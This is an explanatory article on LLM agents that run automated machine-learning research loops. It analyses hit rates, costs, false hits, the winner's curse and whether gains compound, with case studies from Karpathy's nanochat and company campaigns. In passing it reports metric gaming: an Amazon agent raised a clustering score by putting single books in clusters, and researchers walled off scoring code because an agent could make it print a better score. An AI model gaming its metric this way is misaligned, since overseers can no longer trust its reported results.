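# Automated AI research by agents: success rates, search costs and whether small gains compound

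## How an automated research loop works and how its success is counted

In an automated research loop, an AI agent improves machine-learning code by trial and error, without a person choosing each trial. The agent is a large language model that can edit files, run programs and read their output. It changes the code, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the score improved. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. In 2026, Amazon, Meta and the Chinese games company NetEase all described using such loops on their recommendation systems, with between 220 and about 1,600 experiments each.

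Most experiments in an automated research loop fail. Whether the loop is still worth running depends on how often it succeeds, how much each attempt costs, and how large and lasting the gains are. Published success rates range from under 4% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

### The loop, step by step

Training a machine-learning model means repeatedly adjusting the many numbers that make it up until its outputs fit a set of examples. The program that does this is called the training script. It contains many settings, called hyperparameters, that someone has to choose before training begins, such as the number of layers in the model or the size of each adjustment. The model's final score should come from validation data, which are examples held back from training, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them.

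Before the loop starts, a person supplies a working script and picks one number to judge changes by. The script's score becomes the first baseline, which a proposed change must beat. For language models the number is often validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text; lower is better. The person also sets a budget for each run. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), the small program that made the idea popular, gives every run five minutes on one chip, or about twelve experiments an hour.

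Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, set out one pass of their own loop, which spent ten weeks redesigning an image classifier. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes a single change and writes down why the change should help.
3. It edits the script and checks that the new version stays within the budget.
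4. It submits the run and waits.
5. It reads the score and adds it to the log.
6. If the score beats the baseline, the edited script becomes the new baseline. If not, the agent reverts the edit.

The last step makes the loop a hill-climber. It accepts only improvements, so it can't pass through a worse version to reach a much better one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's preference for small, safe proposals to this rule.

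Some loops run several candidates at once, and most isolate the scoring code from the agents. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, kept all measurement outside the files their agents could edit, because an agent with access to the scorer could make it print a better score.

The compute used in a search is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training. A five-minute run on one chip uses a twelfth of a GPU-hour. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) at Meta used 64 chips for a median of about three and a half hours per experiment, or some 225 GPU-hours, about 2,700 times as much as the five-minute run. The full cost of a search also includes running the agent and the time people spend checking results. The agent can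 be the cheap part. In *AutoLR*, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) at NetEase paid 3 to 4 yuan per iteration for their language models, roughly half a US dollar, excluding training.

Counting successes is harder because the same script, run twice, gives two different scores. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a test in which changing only the seed produced a spread about twice the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected from a benchmark of 1,000 questions. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) write *f*(θ, *s*) for the score of a version θ trained with seed *s*, and *F*(θ) for its average over many seeds. The loop searches on single draws of *f*, but a claim of improvement should be about *F*, so an edit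 that does nothing will beat a single earlier run of the baseline about half the time.

The automated research loop descends from automated machine learning, or AutoML. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2012 that drawing hyperparameters at random is an effective way to tune a model, and random search has been the standard comparison ever since. From about 2017, architecture search extended automation to the layout of the network, using evolution or reinforcement learning to choose from options that people had specified. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, used a language model to write candidate programs and an automatic evaluator to select among them, and it improved on known mathematical constructions. AIDE (2025) similarly treated machine-learning engineering as a tree search over candidate programs. The agents of 2026 can often rewrite any part of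 a script and read the research literature for ideas. Critics nevertheless called Karpathy's version a rediscovery of AutoML, and it takes controlled comparisons to determine whether agents beat the older tuners.

### What counts as a hit

A hit is an experiment whose change the agent keeps because it improved the metric. The hit rate is hits divided by experiments run. Both hits and experiments can be counted in different ways, as an invented log of one night's work shows. The model starts at 1.000 bits per byte. The last column gives the results after a person re-ran each apparent improvement, and the version before it, on several fresh seeds.

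| Run | Edit | Score | Decision | Average gain on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger adjustments | 0.994 | Keep | 0.005 |
| 2 | Twice as many layers | – | Crash (out of memory) | – |
| 3 | Different activation function | 1.003 | Revert | – |
| 4 | Smaller batches of examples | 0.993 | Keep | −0.001 |
| 5 | New data loader | – | Crash (coding error) | – |
| 6 | Slower start to training | 0.996 | Revert | – |
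| 7 | Delete an unused component | 0.993 | Keep (same score, simpler code) | – |
| 8 | New attention layer | 0.985 | Keep | 0.007 |
| 9 | Stronger regularisation | 0.989 | Revert | – |
| 10 | Wider layers | – | Crash (over time limit) | – |

The same night supports any of these success rates:

| What goes into the fraction | Result |
|---|---|
| All keeps, out of completed runs | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Improvements, out of completed runs | 3 of 7 (43%) |
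| Improvements, out of all runs | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Improvements that repeat, out of all runs | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Campaigns that ended with a better model | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Success rates can change a lot depending on whether crashed or otherwise invalid trials are counted. Ning and colleagues logged 1,197 trials on three tasks. The agents kept 45, another 592 ran properly without improving anything, and 560 crashed, overran a limit or broke a rule. The success rate is therefore 3.8% of all trials or 7.1% of valid ones. Meta's agents kept 325 of 1,097 completed candidates, or 29.6%, but a further 2,798 attempts failed or went back in the queue, and counting those lowers the rate to about 8%.

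The right denominator depends on what one wants to know. Meta's failures were overwhelmingly infrastructure faults, so 29.6% is the fairer measure of the agent's ideas. The failures used only about 600 of the campaign's 5,600 job-hours, so leaving them out barely distorts the running cost. At Amazon, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* that their more expensive system lost 18% of its iterations to infrastructure faults. An iteration there took 9 to 19 hours, so any estimate of that loop's running cost should include crashes.

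The numerator is harder to count. Some loops keep changes that don't improve performance. The agent's instructions in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), for example, include keeping simpler code that performs equally well, as in run 7. Keeping such a change is sensible, but it isn't a hit. Run 4 is a worse problem because it is a false hit, a kept change that does not really help. In the invented log the cause is seed noise, but a false hit can also come from fitting the validation data or gaming the metric. VentureBeat quoted a user of Karpathy's program who asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. One of Amazon's agents found that its score for how similar the books in a cluster were rose when it allowed more and finer clusters, and the deepest levels ended up with single books in them.

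False hits also harm later experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe what they call a KEEP ratchet, in which code that gets a lucky score becomes the baseline for every later experiment. Because the recorded best score can only improve, its curve looks like steady progress whether or not the underlying model is getting better.

Requiring a minimum margin helps, but how much depends on its size. Meta's loop accepted a candidate only if it beat a noise-measuring run from the same round by at least 0.0005 on the team's error measure. Li and colleagues took that figure from the average difference between earlier noise-measuring runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, an edit with no effect would meet that margin about one time in five. A good part of the 29.6% could therefore be luck, and Li and colleagues advise reading the 325 acceptances as search decisions. The evidence for the final model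 is stronger. In a live test on users, it raised search volume by 0.23%, give or take 0.15, but slowed page loading. Jain and Linares go beyond a margin by re-running the best version on fresh seeds before crediting it, then removing the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones produce the gain.

Counting by campaign gives much higher success rates than counting by experiment, because one good result makes a campaign a success however many of its experiments fail. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that their system at Google beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems, or 80.4%. This rate is per problem, so it can't be meaningfully compared with Meta's 29.6%, which is per experiment.

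Luck also affects the outcome of whole campaigns. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent made four separate attempts at each of six scientific tasks. Gains from routine engineering were nearly the same each time, but on one task the gain depended on a non-obvious rewriting of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four attempts. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, likewise found that independent runs of one agent on one task often level off at quite different scores, and that the gaps persist even after considerable extra computing. A single successful campaign, like a single lucky seed, therefore shows that a result is possible but gives little evidence of how often to expect it.

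Even a carefully counted hit rate leaves out the size of the hits. Yield per run, the hit rate multiplied by the average gain of a hit, puts it back in. The first 42 experiments that Safdar and Saadeldin logged show why one needs it:

| Experiments | Hits | Average gain per hit (percentage points of accuracy) | Yield per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 (67%) | 5.71 | 3.8 |
| 7–13 | 5 (71%) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
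| 14–42 | 6 (21%) | 0.17 | 0.04 |

From the first stretch to the second, the hit rate rose slightly while the yield fell by a factor of about 17. The first change the agent kept accounted for almost 80% of the total accuracy gain on that dataset.

### Three meanings of "compound"

People who run these loops often describe their gains as compounding. They can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the gains add up in one model, that they carry over to larger models, or that they make the next round of research faster.

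Stacking is the most modest claim. Two changes that each help alone may fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds little once the first is in place. The Meta campaign gives a rough measure of the shortfall. If all 325 accepted changes had stacked fully, each worth at least the 0.0005 margin, the total improvement would have been at least 0.16. The actual improvement was 0.0224, about a seventh of that. Some accepted changes never made it into later versions, others presumably overlapped, and some were probably noise. The ten largest contributions in the final model add up to 0.0227, slightly more than the whole net gain, because some of the other retained changes made the model worse. So the real gains did stack, but there were far fewer of them than the number of accepted changes suggests. The main evidence on stacking comes from logs of single loops, particularly those that record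 the running best score as well as the number of changes kept.

Gains transfer if they carry over to larger models or to other tasks. Cheap experiments on small models are useful to a company training large ones only if the findings hold at large scale. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that 20 changes found on a small language model cut the training time of a larger one by 11%. In Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments, some findings did not transfer. Mixup, a technique that blends training images together, lowered their small model's accuracy by 0.68 points but raised a larger model's by 0.77. The effects of two other settings also reversed, and the agent re-tested none of the three until a person prompted it. The larger model was also trained on a harder dataset, which may explain the reversals as much as model size does. Better evidence on transfer comes from re-testing agents'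 discoveries on bigger models and on fresh data.

The strongest claim is that the gains feed back, speeding up the research that produces the next gains. Only this feedback could lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without more people or computing. A loop's gains can stack perfectly and all transfer without any feedback. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent was tuning a different and much smaller model than the one it ran on. Meta's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed fixed for the whole campaign, and a better ranking of search suggestions doesn't improve Claude. Li and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which more wins yield better data for calibrating the agent's objective, but they also found that the later iterations of their campaign added nothing. Logs like theirs can't settle whether such feedback occurs. The relevant evidence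 is what AI companies report about the speed of their own research, economic models of whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder to find, and estimates of how much a shortage of computing for experiments would slow the process.

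## The arithmetic of many cheap, mostly failing experiments

Whether a low hit rate is affordable depends on what each run costs. If every run has the same chance *p* of being a hit, regardless of earlier runs, then *n* runs produce *np* hits on average, or one hit per 1/*p* runs. At an illustrative hit rate of 3%, close to the 3.8% that Ning and colleagues logged, a loop needs about 33 runs per hit.

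If each run independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 3% success rate, one run in 33 succeeds on average, but 33 runs have only a 63% chance of producing a success. Ten runs have a 26% chance, and it takes 99 to reach 95%. In real loops, the success rate tends to fall as the easy improvements run out, and an agent with a wrong idea about the problem can fail many times for the same reason. Both make long streaks of failure more likely than the formula implies.

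### What a hit costs

If one run costs *c* and a fraction *p* of runs succeed, a hit costs *c*/*p* on average. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a five-minute run on one GPU costs 25 cents, so at a 3% hit rate a hit costs about $8 in computing. A run of 1,000 GPU-hours costs $3,000, so at the same hit rate a hit costs $100,000.

The table below adds 50 cents per run for the agent, roughly what NetEase paid, and $50 per hit for half an hour of a person's time. These prices are illustrative, and for now every hit counts as real.

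| | Five-minute runs | 1,000-GPU-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per hit | $8 | $100,000 |
| Agent per hit | $17 | $17 |
| Human checking per hit | $50 | $50 |
| Total per hit | $75 | about $100,000 |

With five-minute runs, computing is a ninth of the total cost, so making the runs cheaper would save very little. With the long runs, computing is almost the whole cost, so it would make sense to spend far more on the agent and on checking than the amounts in the table.

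The agent can cost less than this. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours to work on Karpathy's program. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. SkyPilot put the cost of the agent at $9 and of the GPUs at about $260, at a little over $2 per GPU-hour. Each experiment therefore cost roughly 30 cents, including one cent for the agent. Because of set-up, waiting and idle time, the GPUs were rented for about 70% longer than the five-minute training runs needed, so multiplying run length by the hourly price underestimates the bill.

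A hit that costs $100,000 pays for itself the first time it's used if it cuts the cost of a $50 million training run by 0.2%. An $8 hit may be worth nothing if it helps only a tiny model.

Cost per hit also leaves out the size of the hits, so yield per run (hit rate times average gain per hit) is a better measure for comparison. For example, a loop with a 3% hit rate and an average gain of 1% per hit would yield 0.03% per run. A loop with a 30% hit rate and an average gain of 0.05% would succeed ten times as often but yield only 0.015% per run. If the runs cost the same, the first loop would yield twice as much per dollar.

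Internet companies have for years run many experiments that mostly fail. These are A/B tests, which show two versions of a website to randomly chosen users and compare what the users do. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who booked by a total of 6%, and that the average successful experiment raised it by 0.3%. That implies about 20 successes (8%) and an average gain of 0.024% per experiment. Airbnb presumably considers this worthwhile because its business is very large.

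### How false hits dilute the real ones

The calculations so far assume that every hit is a real improvement. Dropping that assumption requires two more numbers. The false-positive rate is the chance that a change with no effect passes the test, and power is the chance that a change with a real effect passes. As another illustration, suppose an agent runs 700 trials, 3% of the changes are real improvements, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

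Of the 21 real improvements, 80% pass, which is about 17. Of the 679 changes that do nothing, 5% pass, which is about 34. The agent keeps 51 changes, and two thirds of them are false hits. Now run each of the 51 once more, independently, and keep only those that pass again:

| | Real improvements | Changes with no effect | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 21 | 679 | 3% |
| Passed once | 17 | 34 | 33% |
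| Passed twice | 13 | 2 | 89% |

The repeat adds only 7% to the number of runs, because it applies only to changes that have already passed. It rejects three or four real improvements, but at the prices assumed earlier it saves many times what it costs, because people no longer have to examine 51 changes to find 17 good ones. With five-minute runs, the full cost per real improvement falls from about $180 to about $96.

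In general, the share of winning tests that are false is απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)), where α is the false-positive rate, π the share of changes with no real effect, and 1 − β the power. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies this formula to success rates reported by several companies. It uses an α of 2.5% because a conventional 5% test splits its false positives between apparent gains and apparent losses. At Microsoft's success rate of 33%, about 6% of winning tests would be false. At the Airbnb search team's 8%, the share would be 26%, or 59% if the tests had only 20% power. In the 700-trial example, half of the changes kept after one test would be real if α were 2.5%.

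Power is the assumption most likely to fail in a research loop, because it depends on the size of the gain compared with the noise. A standard rule, which Kohavi and colleagues derive, is that 80% power takes about 16σ²/δ² measurements of each version, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the gain to be detected. If the gain is half of σ, the rule calls for 64 runs of each version. Those runs cost $32 in total if each takes five minutes, and $384,000 if each takes 1,000 GPU-hours, which is more than most small gains are worth. Cheap runs therefore make it affordable to check whether small gains are real, as well as to search for them. A loop that skips the repeats has low power for small gains. At 20% power, the share of real improvements among the kept changes in the 700-trial example drops from 33% to 11%.

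The false-positive rate can also be higher than 5%. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), language models analysed experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When they could try different adjustments to the same data over ten rounds, seeing each result, they found a "significant" effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments. When each analysis had to be fixed before the next batch of data came in, the rate was 5.4–7.9%. A 10% rate in the 700-trial example would mean 68 false hits alongside the 17 real ones. For the same reason, an independent repeat needs fresh validation data as well as a fresh seed. A new seed removes lucky training runs, but a change that happens to suit one set of validation examples will pass on them again.

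Making the first test stricter instead would remove false hits, but also many real ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares rules for accepting an agent's changes to itself. Keeping the best scorer improved the final system by an average of 7.04 percentage points over 30 runs, even though some of the accepted changes were false hits. A Bonferroni-style rule, which tightens the threshold as the number of tests grows, improved it by only 2.35 points. False hits that have no effect do little harm to the final model, so a loop can tolerate many of them if nobody counts them as progress. Changes that make the model worse but pass by luck do the damage.

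### Why the best score overstates the gain

Even when the winning change is a real improvement, its measured gain is usually too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. A measured gain is the true gain plus noise. The idea with the highest of many measured gains was probably both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't recur when someone reruns the experiment.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for how much the best measured gain overstates the true one. In its simplest form, the formula assumes that the true gains and the noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations *s* and *e*. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). The best of *n* ideas measures on average κ of these standard deviations above the mean, where κ is about 1.03 for 4 ideas, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. On average, only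 a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of that lead is real.

This matters for how to spend a budget. Suppose that the true gains have a standard deviation of 1 unit, that a single run has noise of 2 units, and that there is money for 1,000 runs. One can test 1,000 ideas once each, or fewer ideas several times and average the scores. The invented numbers give:

| Ideas | Runs per idea | Best measured gain | True gain of that idea |
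|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

(Gains are in units above the average idea.) The plan with the highest score yields the smallest true gain, because it selects mostly for luck. Testing in stages can do better than any of these plans, since it repeats runs only for ideas that might win. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 attempts by agents to train a small language model in fewer steps. The better agents screened ideas with one run, gave borderline results three, and did the eight runs required for an official record attempt only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

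Hu and Tang tested their account on language models that rewrite their own instructions. This task differs from editing training code but uses the same keep-if-better rule. When the loops chose between versions using 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The curse was worst where there was little left to gain. Starting from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 questions reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0 points. The formula implies this, because *s* shrinks as the true differences between ideas shrink, and luck then makes up more of the winner's lead. Gains found late in a long search, when little is left to improve, are therefore the most suspect.

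In an extreme example from website testing, a published experiment with 919 visits found that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. In their 2026 paper, Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites, each with over two thousand times as many users, and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them clearly different from zero.

Luck alone can also push up the running best score, though not very often. Suppose a baseline and 700 edits all have the same true performance, and a loop keeps an edit whenever it sets a new best score. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on, which adds up to about six apparent improvements. That is fewer than the 34 false hits in the earlier example, because each lucky record raises the score that later edits must beat. A lucky record may also block small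 but real improvements. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they couldn't establish how many real gains it blocks.

Confirming winners doesn't always help. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a winner on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 questions in total, whole runs using this rule ended 1.6 points (give or take 1.2) below runs using the plain keep-if-better rule. The rule had to split an already tiny set of questions, whereas the repeat in the 700-trial example adds new measurements. The case for repeating everything is weaker if new test data are expensive.

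### More draws, and how rare large successes change the answer

Suppose now that one can measure ideas without noise and that their gains follow a bell curve. The best of 100 ideas is then expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Ten times the search raises the expected distance above the mean by just 29%, because the bell curve falls so fast that ideas much better than the current best hardly exist.

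Trying more ideas helps much more when very large gains are rare but not extremely rare. A common model is a power law, in which the chance that an idea's gain exceeds *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −*a*. The smaller *a* is, the fatter the tail, and the largest gain among *n* ideas grows roughly as *n* to the power 1/*a*.

| Distribution of gains | Growth in the expected best from 100 to 1,000 draws |
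|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.3 times |
| Power law, *a* = 3 | 2.2 times |
| Power law, *a* = 2 | 3.2 times |
| Power law, *a* = 1.5 | 4.6 times |

How carefully to test each idea also depends on the tails of the distribution of gains. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that a few large, precise experiments are best when the tails are not too fat, and many small ones are best when they are very fat. With thin tails, a small test is so noisy compared with the plausible gains that it rarely changes anyone's mind. With fat tails, most of the total value lies in a few enormous successes, which even a crude test will detect. More precise tests would add only the smaller gains.

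*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early draft of the same work, put the dividing line at *a* = 3 in the power law above. It used about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing to estimate that *a* was between 1 and 2, well within the range that favors many small tests, and concluded that Bing's average test was unnecessarily large. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) similarly found that the best number of tests at Netflix was typically much larger than the number the company was running.

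Both results assume that additional ideas are as good as the existing ones. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* warns that average quality may fall when a company tries ten times as many. This is the weak point in applying the argument to research agents. An agent that proposes 1,000 variations on the same learning-rate setting is drawing from a narrow part of the distribution of research ideas, where large successes may not exist. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, although the best of them made large gains by combining familiar ones. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) fits a curve to 3,003 experiments on detecting car collisions. On that curve, ten times as many runs close only about 22% of the remaining gap to the estimated best score. Any fat tail also has to end somewhere because metrics have limits, such as 100%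 for accuracy.

A contest called the nanoGPT speedrun provides some evidence that improvements in AI training are uneven in size. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. The average record made training about 4.6% faster, but one, which adopted a newly released software library, made it 30% faster. This only suggests a fat tail. The list leaves out every failed attempt, so we can't use it to work out the full distribution of ideas or the hit rate.

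### How gains combine

Improvements in speed multiply. If each of *k* changes makes training faster by a fraction *g*, together they make it (1 + *g*)ᵏ times as fast. When the total gain is small, this is almost the same as adding. Airbnb's 20 gains of 0.3% come to 6.2% when multiplied and 6.0% when added. The difference becomes large only with many sizeable gains. The 77 speedrun records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. That is equivalent to 77 gains of 4.6% each, which would give only a 4.5-fold speed-up if added. The records are evidence that dozens of modest improvements can compound, but people, sometimes working with agents, set all of them, so it remains unclear whether a single agent's loop would find as many.

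Faster training also lowers the cost of the next experiment, at least when that experiment requires retraining the whole model. In the speedrun, *c* has fallen about 31-fold. The cost per hit has also fallen if the hit rate dropped by a smaller factor, but the list of records doesn't show how far the hit rate has dropped.

Multiplying the gains is valid only if each change is worth the same whatever else is in the model, and often it isn't. Two changes may fix the same weakness or use up the same limited time. For example, a wider model and a longer warm-up can each help alone but together leave too few training steps. One change may also shift the best value of another setting. In Prime Intellect's runs, the agent Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new way of normalising the updates had made them useless. Conversely, when the agent Fable 5 ran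 out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs that were each harmful alone and found some that helped together, which a search that accepts only single improvements would miss.

A loop that tests each change on top of the earlier ones accounts for any overlap, because it measures only what each change adds. Overlap is a bigger problem when someone merges changes from separate searches or keeps old changes without re-testing them. Combinations are best tested with cheap runs. Twenty changes make 190 pairs, and testing each pair once would cost about $48 with five-minute runs and $570,000 with 1,000-GPU-hour runs, at the assumed prices. SkyPilot's agent used its 16 chips partly to test combinations, running grids of 10 to 13 settings at once.

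### When cheap search beats fewer, better-chosen experiments

A team trying to improve a large model could test carefully chosen ideas on it directly, or search widely on a small model and test only the winners on the large one. Karpathy favours the second plan, and Fortune (2026) quotes him describing agents that tune small models while the most promising ideas move up to "increasingly larger scales".

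Whether to screen ideas on a small model first depends mainly on *t*, the share of small-model winners that also help the large model. In the running example, a large test costs $3,000 and the small-scale search adds a negligible amount, so each success on the large model costs about $3,000/*t*. That comes to $6,000 if half of the winners carry over and $30,000 if one in ten does, compared with $100,000 for testing unscreened ideas with a 3% hit rate. Screening stops saving money only when *t* falls to 3%, because winning on the small model then makes an idea no more likely to help the large one.

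If an experienced researcher can pick ideas that work on the large model 20% of the time, each success costs $15,000, and cheap search is the better value only if *t* is above 20%. The comparison therefore depends on whether small experiments predict the large model's behaviour better than good judgement does. False hits also lower *t*. If half of the real improvements carry over but only a third of the kept changes are real, *t* is 17%, below the researcher's 20%. Repeating the test of each kept change once, independently, raises *t* to about 44%, which makes the search cheaper per success.

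The two approaches can also be combined, because an agent or a person can choose among proposals before running any of them. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) reports a 10.7% improvement from 100 runs with this method and 7.1% without it, not counting the cost of the extra judging. Judging saves more money when each run is more expensive. Doubling a 3% hit rate saves about $4 of computing per hit with five-minute runs and $50,000 with 1,000-GPU-hour runs. The judging could easily cost as much as the $4 saved on the shorter runs.

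Nobody has a general estimate of *t*, and the evidence is mixed. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that first appeared in the speedrun, was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But SkyPilot's agent saw rankings change between two types of chip, even though the faster one completed only about 9% more training steps in five minutes. A lower final learning rate sometimes won on the slower chip and consistently lost on the faster one. If such a small difference can reverse a result, we should expect more reversals between a five-minute run and one lasting weeks, at least for settings that depend on how long training lasts.

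Screening also loses ideas that fail on the small model but would have helped the large one, and *t* doesn't count this loss. In SkyPilot's search, models with ten or more layers all crashed or scored worse because they couldn't train for enough steps in five minutes. This is little evidence about whether depth helps with more time. METR cites a 2025 finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest gains in efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A search on small models would undervalue or discard these ideas. Searching on small models is therefore best suited to improvements whose value changes little with scale, and a team that relies on it still needs to reserve some large runs for ideas that failed on the small model.

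## Logs of single research loops

In March 2026, Karpathy himself made the best-known attempt to search on a small model and use the findings on a larger one. He used nanochat, his code for training a small chat model from scratch, which has a public leaderboard. Entrants try to cut the time that eight H100 chips need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The leaderboard also includes records set by people, so it allows a rough comparison between agents and people, which most logs of research loops don't.

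### Karpathy's runs of March 2026

Karpathy gave three sets of counts that month, with hit rates from 3% to 18%. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the chart that came with the public program, which shows 83 five-minute experiments on one GPU. The agent kept 15 of them, or 18%. (The labelled points begin with the unchanged baseline. If that is one of the 15, the rate is 14 of 82, or 17%.) Tan also gives a count from a bigger version that Karpathy was running on eight H100s with the full nanochat code. It had kept 29 of 276 changes, or 11%. The third set, which Fortune and many others repeated, was about 700 experiments over two days with about 20 improvements, or 3%.

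Part of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Settings that suit longer training do badly in a five-minute run. The first change on the chart halved the batch, the amount of text the model reads between adjustments, so that more adjustments fitted into the time. A user at The New Guard got similar results running the program on a consumer graphics card. The agent kept 7 of 33 changes (21%) and improved the score by 3.5%, mostly through better learning rates and a different model width. The full nanochat code was harder to improve because people had already spent months tuning it.

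The rest may be a difference in counting. The 276-experiment run had 29 kept changes and the 700-experiment run had about 20, although a loop's tally of kept changes can only grow. Either these were separate searches, or the 20 are the changes that survived further checks. The dates would fit a single search, since the 276-experiment count appeared around the program's release on 7 March and the record built on the 20 changes dates from 9 March. If it was one search, 11% of experiments produced a change that was initially kept, 3% produced one that also passed the checks, and at least three in ten of the changes initially kept failed them. Either way, the three figures don't show a hit rate falling over time.

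Most of the changes that worked were new values for existing settings. The chart lists learning rates for particular parts of the model, a longer slow-down at the end of training, one extra layer, and narrower attention windows, which limit how much of the earlier text some layers can use. A few changes fixed oversights, which was useful but introduced no new methods. The agent noticed that the value embeddings, one group of weights, had no regularisation, the usual penalty against overfitting. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, points out that skilled people had worked on the code for months without spotting this. The agent also found that a scaling factor was missing from the attention mechanism, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

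Some gains disappeared when a later session retested them. A 5% warm-up, a gentler start to training, is among the improvements on the chart, but Karpathy later noted that it did not reproduce. A particular random seed, which could only have helped by luck, also failed to reproduce. adlrocha quotes Karpathy's comment that "these things are fragile". The sessions still made progress overall. One 10.5-hour session on a single H100, which began by reapplying earlier improvements, lowered validation bits per byte by 2.8%.

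The leaderboard record is a better test, because the agent found the 20 changes on a 12-layer model and Karpathy applied them to one with 24 layers. His notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* also show how much scores vary by chance. Seven identical runs of the previous record's recipe had CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, with an average of 0.257, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. With the agent's changes and about 8% less training text per parameter, five runs averaged 0.269. The increase in the average is about four times its standard error, if the new runs vary as much as the old ones. Judging by CORE alone, Karpathy could have shortened training further, but he stopped when validation bits per byte was only just better than the previous record's. The 11% saving therefore comes from a fair comparison between models of about equal quality.

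The record run used all 20 changes together, so it can't show that each one helped the larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which relays Karpathy's announcement, describes the changes as additive. If they contributed equally, each made training about 0.6% faster. The increase in scale was also modest. Training the 24-layer model costs about $43 at $3 per GPU-hour, so the speedup is weak evidence that the changes would help models that cost millions to train.

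The earlier records on the same leaderboard put the agent's contribution in proportion:

| Date (2026) | Main change | Found by | Hours to match GPT-2 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | People | 3.04 | – |
| 2 February | Lower-precision arithmetic | People | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5 February | Larger batches | People | 2.76 | 5% |
| 3 March | Different training text | People | 2.02 | 27% |
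| 9 March | About 20 changes | Agent | 1.80 | 11% |

The agent's two days of work saved more than either of the February records, but a user called ddudek saved more than twice as much by finding that Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset worked much better than the existing one. Karpathy had tried several other datasets, always with worse results. An agent in the public version of the loop could not have made this discovery, because Karpathy put the data preparation in a file that the agent may not edit.

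The February record for larger batches shows that a good setting for one model may not suit another. Karpathy found that nanochat's batch of about half a million tokens (pieces of words) suited a 12-layer model, while a 26-layer model did better with a million. A month later, the biggest single gain in the five-minute runs came from cutting the batch to a quarter of a million, a setting that would probably have made the large model worse. In February, Karpathy had addressed the problem with a rule that sets the batch size from the model's depth, which is more useful than any single value.

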